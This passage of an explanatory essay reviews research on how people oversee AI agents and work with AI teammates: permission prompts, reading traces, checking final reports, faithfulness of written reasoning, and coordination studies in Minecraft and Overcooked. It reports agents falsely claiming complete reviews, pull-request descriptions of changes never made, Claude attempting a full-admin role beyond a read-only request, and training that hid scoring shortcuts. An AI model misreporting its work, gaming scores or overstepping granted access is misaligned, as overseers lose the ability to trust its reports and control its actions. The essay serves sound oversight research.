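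Fewer permission requests would probably help, because testers' attention declined so much over a session. But that would not be enough, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. The content of each request may matter too. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked the action because it did not match what the person had asked for. A person might have noticed the problem quickly if the permission request had listed the read access to billing data they wanted next to the control over the entire account that the role would give. The experiment didn't compare wordings, so its results can't show how much this would help.

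The agent should therefore rarely ask the shop's developer for approval, and each request should describe the consequences of the step. Before deleting payment records, the agent should tell her how many it will delete and whether a backup exists. It should also ask before deploying new software, because although she can usually go back to the old version, customers may already have paid twice by then. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

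Participants in the Magentic-UI study also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, not just accept or refuse. This seems sensible, because the developer may want to archive the duplicate records rather than keep them in place or lose them.

### How experienced users supervise

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom. Yet experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*.

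One interpretation is that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch for signs of trouble. That may be a better use of their attention, given how few dangerous commands the paid testers caught. But someone who approves each step in advance has less need to interrupt, so experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't show that they catch more errors.

Knowledge of the subject seems to help more clearly. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, an instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 percent of experts' sessions still ended in success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests, compared with 4 percent of novices' sessions. This is weak support for the idea that experts can work with less explanation. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether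 the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the rating may partly reflect how well the session went.

### Reading the record of an agent's steps

A developer who didn't watch the agent can look through its *trace*, a record of its steps, often with its stated reasons and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people can find errors this way. They first compared three ways of summarising a trace, with 12 participants. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A text with citations linked each statement to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions.

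| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled wrong answers correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Handled right answers correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 390 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an agent can follow a sensible series of steps and still misread a price in one of them. The specification directs attention to the result instead. However, each format came with different tasks, so some of the difference may come from task difficulty.

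In the next experiment, which was better controlled, twelve new participants judged answers from an agent running on GPT-5. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants used either the ordinary trace or a new interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. With the new interface, accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent and average time fell from 233 to 221 seconds. Neither change is large enough to mean much in such a small group.

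Based on the published averages, the gain also came from participants rejecting fewer right answers. They wrongly rejected two of the 24 right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, although the new one's more elaborate explanation helped them find errors about 40 seconds faster. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.6 with the ordinary trace and 4.8 with the new interface.

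Boxes on chest X-rays had a similar effect. Physicians who saw them rejected fewer correct suggestions but were no better at rejecting wrong ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement it wrongly recorded as met also got a check mark.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites a finding that wordy reasoning traces can impair users' performance and leave them with a poor sense of how well they are doing. The paper also notes that most tools for overseeing agents are designed for users with the time and motivation for careful inspection. Someone who delegates a task to save time may have neither.

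### Can the final report be trusted?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' final reports against logs of what they had done. The researchers gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and hid one to four defects in each task's files. The files were short enough for each model to process all of them at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

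In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, it falsely claimed that the review was complete. It didn't mention the gap in another 27.5 percent, and disclosed it in 19.6 percent. Even if the agent claimed a complete review every time it opened all the files, fewer than half of such claims would be true (366 of 775).

These false claims hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more, 76.8 percent, but their readers at least knew that someone had to look at the remaining files.

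Using subagents did not solve the problem. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the work to subagents, the models more often opened every file. But when reviews were still incomplete, the models hid the gap in 83 to 100 percent of them, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model may pass on subagents' claims without checking them. This gives some support to Jang and Sundar's call for coordination explanations, though an explanation written by the same agent could contain the same false claims.

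These rates don't apply to all work. The researchers chose demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, and they refined the tasks mainly on a Claude Opus model. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful whether or not the agent did the work, but they did not test this.

*MCAIR* (2026) treats a false claim of completion as a mismatch between the agent's report and the record of what it did, not as evidence that the agent intended to deceive. By this definition, an agent that departs from its instructions can still report faithfully if it clearly discloses the change. For example, if the shop's agent couldn't run the payment tests, it should say so instead of implying that they passed.

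#### Descriptions of code changes

Reports about finished code appear to be much more accurate. Coding agents often submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that comes with a written description and that a reviewer can accept or reject. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents and found that 1.7 percent had descriptions that poorly matched the code. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. In a smaller set of mismatches that the researchers classified by hand, the most common problem, at 45.4 percent, was a description of changes the agent had not made.

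The true rate may be higher, because the researchers used an automatic score that missed nearly half of the clear mismatches in a sample they had checked by hand. But *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) concludes that agents' descriptions generally fit their edits. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described individual changes slightly better than human programmers did, but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse. These two other studies measured how similar the description was to the code or to the individual change notes, which is not quite the same as measuring whether it was true.

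Difficulty explains part of the difference from the review tasks, but the kind of claim probably matters too. Both the agent and the reviewer can compare a description of edits with the edits themselves, but if an agent claims to have read 40 files, nothing in the finished work shows whether it did. Reviewers seem to notice mismatches in pull requests, since they accepted 28.3 percent of those with badly matching descriptions, compared with 80.0 percent of the others. However, some of the rejected requests may have contained bad or unfinished code.

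Reviewers also want to know why an agent made a change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that pull requests rejected for poor design often lacked a rationale. It recommends attaching a "confidence card" with the agent's plan, main assumptions, rejected alternatives and known edge cases. Reviewers would then not have to guess the agent's reasons, provided the card gives the real ones.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

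Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but this text is not always faithful to how they reached the result. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) illustrates the problem with a question that contains a misleading hint. The hint changes the model's answer but does not appear in the written reasoning, which gives other grounds, so a reader who checked every step would not learn why the model answered as it did.

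Researchers can measure how faithfully a model's stated reasoning reflects what influenced its answer by adding hints and counting how often the reasoning reveals their influence. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and others, reasoning models revealed that they had used a hint in only 1 to 20 percent of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). That paper also cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 models with freely available weights, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. Because the range is so wide, a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

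The faithfulness of written reasoning also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that such reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. At other times it can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. An agent tracing the shop's bug through several files may well need its notes. A sentence added afterwards to justify the fix is less trustworthy, because the agent has already made the change. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) similarly warns that agents' plans and their reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that had no effect on the outcome.

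Training can also make reasoning less open. Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to gaming the scoring became 61 percent rarer, while the share of scoring shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

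### What the developer can check

The shop's developer can verify much of the agent's report without relying on the agent's word:

| Claim in the report | Independent evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "I changed these two files." | The version-control system's record of every changed line | Whether the changes are good |
| "All tests pass." | A fresh run of the tests, started by the developer | Whether the tests cover the bug |
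| "The fix is live." | The version number on the live server | Whether it works with real payments |
| "I read all the payment code." | The log of files the agent opened | Whether it took account of what it read |
| "Nothing else is affected." | Wider tests, and monitoring after deployment | Faults that neither has revealed yet |
| "I chose this fix because it was the safest." | None that shows what led to the choice | Whether this was the real reason |

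The second claim needs particular care if the agent wrote the tests. The developer can run the new test on the old code, where it should fail because the bug is still there, and then on the new code, where it should pass. A test that passes on both doesn't show that the agent fixed anything.

For the fourth claim, the log has to come from the software that runs the agent, because if the agent lists the files itself, that list is only another part of its report. The log must also be complete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, warns that an agent may appear to have skipped a task because some of its actions took place outside the chat log. Few developers will read such a log, but a program can compare the files the agent should have read with those it opened, as Smyth and colleagues did, and flag the missing ones.

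Some checks take only seconds. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to make sure that a pull request contains changes, that its description isn't suspiciously short for the amount of code, and that no placeholder text remains.

The agent's reasons are the hardest part to verify, but the developer can test any that are claims about the software. If the agent writes that the shop's software charged customers again whenever the bank was slow to respond, she can simulate a slow response and see whether a second charge appears. By Fok and Weld's argument about verifiable explanations, being able to check the explanation makes it useful even if the agent found the fix in some other way. If she wants to know whether the agent will handle the next bug as carefully, she needs to know how it actually found this fix, and its own account is poor evidence of that.

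## Systems that work alongside a person on a shared task

An AI partner and a person choose their next moves at the same time, so an explanation has to arrive during the work, where it competes for the person's attention. A software agent, by contrast, can report when it finishes. A person working with an AI partner is like a cook sharing a kitchen. She may need to know whether the other cook is about to fetch more onions before she goes to get them herself, and she can't stop chopping for long to find out.

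Beaudouin and colleagues predicted that a system acting as a partner would need a different explanation from one acting as a delegate. One of the most thorough experiments on the partner role used the building game Minecraft, and at first sight its results also support their suggestion that experts need less explanation.

### Building a house with an AI teammate

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, asked 30 people aged 18 to 23 to work with an AI teammate in a game to build a four-level, 89-part house as quickly as possible. The teammate could chop wood, mine stone and make tools, and it left spare materials in a shared chest. Only the participant could build, but they could gather materials too. Participants couldn't message the teammate, but they could see its view of the game on their screens.

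The teammate followed simple rules. It inferred what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood, and chose its next job based on that and on facts such as the amount of wood in the chest. Its rules for choosing jobs changed as the house progressed through five phases.

Each participant first built the house alone and then three times with the teammate, in random order:

- with no explanation
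- with a short status text, such as "Chop Birch Wood"
- with the teammate's current rules drawn as a decision tree, in which the active branch lit up

The researchers told participants that they were working with three different AIs, but all three were the same program. For half the participants, the two explanations also covered what the program had inferred about their activity.

A separate experiment with 48 people measured what viewers learned from these displays. They watched about ten minutes of play in each condition and answered questions every two minutes. Neither display improved their knowledge of what was happening in the game, which they could already see. Both helped them understand how the teammate made decisions, and the tree helped more. Only the tree made them significantly better at predicting what the teammate would do.

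The tree did not lead to the fastest builds, so prediction was not all that mattered. The researchers split the 30 builders by their speed when working alone into 13 slower "novices" and 17 faster "experts". Novices finished significantly sooner with the status text than with either the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no benefit. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They also did worse when the display included the teammate's inferences about them as well as its choice of jobs.

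### Do experts need less?

The "experts" in this experiment were fast Minecraft players. None had encountered the teammate before, so they did not know its weaknesses, whereas Beaudouin and colleagues described a radiologist who knew the weaknesses of a particular tool. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already expected roughly what a cooperative teammate would do, so the display added little and distracted them. This is plausible, but the researchers had tuned the teammate to be helpful. If it had sometimes fetched the wrong stone, experts might have needed the display to notice the mistake.

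The statistical evidence about experts is also fairly weak. The researchers divided participants into experts and novices after noticing two clusters in their solo times. The published test of whether explanations slowed experts corresponds to a p-value of about 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the test appears to have treated each expert's two builds, one for each kind of explanation, as if they came from different people, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

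The experiment suggests that during fast shared work, skilled people may lose more time reading an explanation than they gain from it. Novices may need a short explanation. The experiment does not show that experts need less explanation in general.

Relying on participants' ratings would have led designers towards the wrong display. Both novices and experts rated the teammate as more intelligent and felt closer to it with the tree than with no explanation, but the tree made neither group faster. Radiologists similarly liked heatmaps that changed almost none of their decisions.

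### Knowing what a partner will do next

Research on teamwork helps explain why a few words can be enough. Mueller and colleagues describe coordination as depending on "interpredictability", meaning that each team member can predict what the others will do. This depends on shared knowledge of each member's role, skills and routines. A builder who knows that her AI teammate is fetching birch can fetch stone instead, without knowing why it chose birch.

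When an AI system works alongside a person, its explanations have to be accurate and stay true long enough for the person to act on them. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studies an agent that makes soup with a person in the video game Overcooked-AI. At every step, the agent picks one of twelve subtasks, such as collecting an onion or serving soup, based on the current state of the kitchen, and it has no plan beyond that subtask. A message that the agent is getting an onion is faithful, because the subtask controls its movements. But the agent may switch to another subtask a moment later, so the message can be a poor guide to what it will do next.

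In Fernandes and Sardinha's experiment, 38 people played four sessions with text explanations, spoken explanations, or none. The explanations made no significant difference to performance, though there was a trend towards faster improvement among people who received them. Many participants were experienced gamers, who may have needed little help. Spoken explanations, but not text ones, significantly weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech leads people to expect a real partnership, which an agent that only reacts can't provide.

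They also describe work on the same game by Wang and others, who used a separate model to predict the agent's next actions and displayed the predictions to the player. This improved coordination even though the agent was a black box, which suggests that knowing a partner's next moves can help even without knowing the reasons for them.

### Acting as expected, or explaining the difference

People usually want an explanation when someone does something they didn't expect. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, conclude that a planning system can avoid confusing a person either by behaving as she expects or by correcting her expectation, which it does by telling her where her model of the task differs from its own. They call the second option *model reconciliation*.

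A simple example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm before it moves, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the arm would expect the same plan without the second step, and might think the robot is wasting time. Telling them that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in clears up the confusion. They don't need to hear how the robot grips blocks or finds its way, because neither surprised them.

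The shortest explanation may not work for long, though. The robot also has to lower its torso before it moves, and tucking in the arm does this automatically. If the person later learns only that the torso must be low, she will expect a separate step for that, and the plan will look wrong again. A slightly longer explanation avoids this problem by including both the requirement that the torso be low and the fact that tucking in the arm lowers it.

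Another example shows when it might be better to act as expected. A robot is crossing a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an outdated map. The map shows a clear path near the goal and a path near the start blocked by fire, but the path near the goal is actually blocked and the one near the start is clear. The robot could also take a third route, but it would have to clear rubble first.

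Sreedharan and colleagues propose choosing the plan with the lowest total of three costs:

total = cost of the route + cost of explaining + penalty for remaining surprise

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best route costs 10 and the rubble route 16. If the robot takes the best route without explanation, the commander will think it is heading into a fire, which adds a penalty of 30. If it takes the rubble route without explanation, she will only wonder why it ignored an easier path, which adds 8. The totals then depend on how much it costs to communicate each fact:

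| Plan | 2 per fact | 7 per fact | 12 per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route, two facts explained | **14** | 24 | 34 |
| Rubble route, one fact explained | 18 | **23** | 28 |
| Rubble route, no explanation | 24 | 24 | **24** |
| Best route, no explanation | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When communication is easy, the robot should take the best route and correct both errors on the commander's map. As it becomes harder, perhaps because she is busy or the radio link is poor, a slower route that needs less explanation becomes the better choice. The choice depends heavily on the weights given to speed and communication. If someone is trapped at the other end of the building, a faster route matters much more than saving a few seconds of the commander's attention.

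In a user study that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, most participants who received explanations of this kind correctly judged whether a robot's plan was valid and the best available. When other participants had to explain a plan using as little information as possible, most of their explanations matched the shortest ones the method generates. But the participants who judged plans were not doing a job of their own at the same time.

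The method is difficult to use mainly because it requires a model of what the person believes. The basic version assumes that this model is exact. If the model is only approximate, the system can look for an explanation that would work for every set of beliefs she might plausibly hold, but such an explanation may include facts she already knows.

### When an update makes the team worse

A person's model of a system can also become wrong because the system changes. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The system is right 95 percent of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a new version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

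The accuracy formula from the first section shows how this could hurt. Suppose that all the old system's errors concerned younger patients, and that the doctor caught every one without spoiling any correct predictions. Together they were always right:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1

If all the new system's errors concern elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks, she catches none of them:

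0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

The system has become more accurate, and the doctor's decisions have become worse.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in an online game. An AI assistant called Marvin judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, and was right 80 percent of the time at first. A worker who accepted Marvin's verdict gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button that always gave the correct answer but paid nothing. Accepting every verdict earned nothing on average, because 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

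The researchers set the correct answers at random, so workers could not become good at the task itself and could only become experts on Marvin. The game therefore isolates the kind of knowledge that Beaudouin and colleagues' radiologist has, which the medical experiments mostly did not test. It shows that this knowledge can be valuable even without any skill at the task.

Halfway through, some workers received an updated version of Marvin that was right 85 percent of the time. They did better than workers with no update if the new version made no new kinds of error (for example, if it now failed only on small blue squares), but worse if it did, because they had to learn again when to trust Marvin.

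The payments made this outcome likely. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed could earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the update could add at most 15 cents to that worker's earnings, less than the penalty for accepting a single wrong verdict. An update with some new errors could still be worthwhile if the penalty for mistakes were smaller or the improvement larger.

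Marvin is an adviser, but updating a system that works as a partner could cause the same problem. If an update made the Minecraft teammate stop collecting birch, a builder who relied on it would find the chest empty.

New errors may be common when developers retrain a model. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. They measured compatibility as

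cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

The new models performed better in every comparison, but their compatibility was only 40 to 76 percent. Real updates usually start from a better model than one trained on 200 examples, so they would probably lose fewer correct answers.

Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing the new version during training for mistakes that the old version did not make. In these tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could require a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring updates to each user. The gains varied widely between users.

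The developer could also tell people what has changed. The doctor might only need to be told that the new version is less reliable for elderly patients. Like the fact about the robot's arm, this corrects only the part of her model that is now wrong. The experiment with Marvin didn't test such a warning, so its results don't show how much of the loss a warning would prevent.

### Why the need for explanation falls and returns

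People adapt to their technology and also change it. Mackay (1990), in *Users and Customizable Software*, called this *co-adaptation* and studied it partly through an email program that let people write rules for sorting their messages. Some users applied the rules after reading their messages, to file them, and the developers redesigned the program to support this.

Mackay also interviewed 51 staff members of a computing project at MIT and examined their settings files. They were most likely to customise their software when they first joined, and most did so less over time, regardless of technical skill. Some events, especially those that made people reflect on how they used the software, prompted them to customise it again. When the software changed, those who had customised it tried to make the new version behave like the old one, or refused to use it.

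Customising software isn't the same as needing an explanation, but the need for explanation probably follows a similar pattern. A simple model, devised here as an illustration, shows why. Let *p* be the chance that a person would wrongly predict her partner's next move without a message, *s* the time she would lose as a result, and *t* the time it takes to read the message. If the message always corrects a wrong prediction, it saves time on average when

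p·s > t

Suppose that a builder wastes 30 seconds if she fetches wood that her teammate is already fetching, and that a status message takes 2 seconds to read. With a new teammate, she might guess wrong one time in five, so each message saves her an average of 6 seconds, more than it takes to read. Once she knows the teammate well and guesses wrong only one time in 30, each message saves an average of 1 second, less than it takes to read. If an update makes the teammate's behaviour unfamiliar, she guesses wrong more often and the messages are once again worth reading.

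A decision tree takes longer to read than a status text, so it is worthwhile only if *p* or *s* is larger. Skilled players may start with a low *p* if they already know what a sensible teammate would do, which would explain the experts' results in Minecraft.

Familiarity can also make a change harder to notice. Sreedharan and colleagues note that people ask for fewer explanations from someone they trust, even when that person's behaviour puzzles them. A person who has stopped asking may miss the first signs that her partner works differently, so the system should announce a change without being asked. According to Mueller and colleagues, members of good teams habitually tell one another about changes that some may have missed.

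People may build understanding through experience more slowly with an AI than with a person. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly played the AI. Teams with this supposed AI performed worse overall than all-human teams, though not significantly so on easy tasks, and they benefited less from experience. How team members communicated made no significant difference. People's beliefs about a partner may therefore slow their learning, regardless of what the partner explains.

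### What explanation costs during the work

The evidence largely supports the objection that continuous explanations distract people. The experts in Minecraft lost time. However, scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between working with explanations and working without them. With only 30 participants, the study could have been too small to detect a modest effect, but people may also fail to notice how much reading a display distracts them.

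When Fernandes and Sardinha tried out their cooking agent on eight graduate students, it explained itself at every step, and the students struggled to understand the messages, let alone react to them. In the main experiment, the agent explained itself only at moments that mattered for coordination. Fernandes and Sardinha also cite a study by Zhang and others, in which people preferred an AI that offered information without being asked but found too much information distracting, particularly once they had settled into a way of working together.

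Explaining the obvious can also mislead. Mueller and colleagues note that people who hear an explanation of something they already understand may infer that they have misunderstood it. A builder who reads that her AI teammate needs an axe to chop wood might wonder whether something has happened to its axe.

But a system that never communicates also causes problems. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) tested a language-model partner that used its uncertainty to decide when to communicate. Participants trusted it significantly more than a version that never communicated, and rated its behaviour as more appropriate. The silent version spent no time on messages, but people who worked with it needed substantially more steps to reach the goal because they and the system didn't share information. Unnecessary messages also reduced efficiency. This is direct evidence that the timing of communication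 matters, though the messages included ordinary exchanges of information as well as explanations.

A language model can also help people coordinate with less work by answering their questions as they arise. *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models* (2026) compared three kinds of AI assistant with conventional search for people looking for information together. The assistants generally made the task less demanding and reduced the effort it took, but made no significant difference to frustration or to how well people thought they had done. The question-answering assistant improved on conventional search most broadly, particularly in how well people shared information and kept track of one another's work. The experiment compared types of assistant, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from explanation.

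Unlike a constant display, explanations given on request let the person choose a moment when the interruption causes little disruption. However, she has to know that there is something to ask about. A builder who finds the chest empty can ask why, but she may not think to ask whether last night's update changed what her teammate collects.
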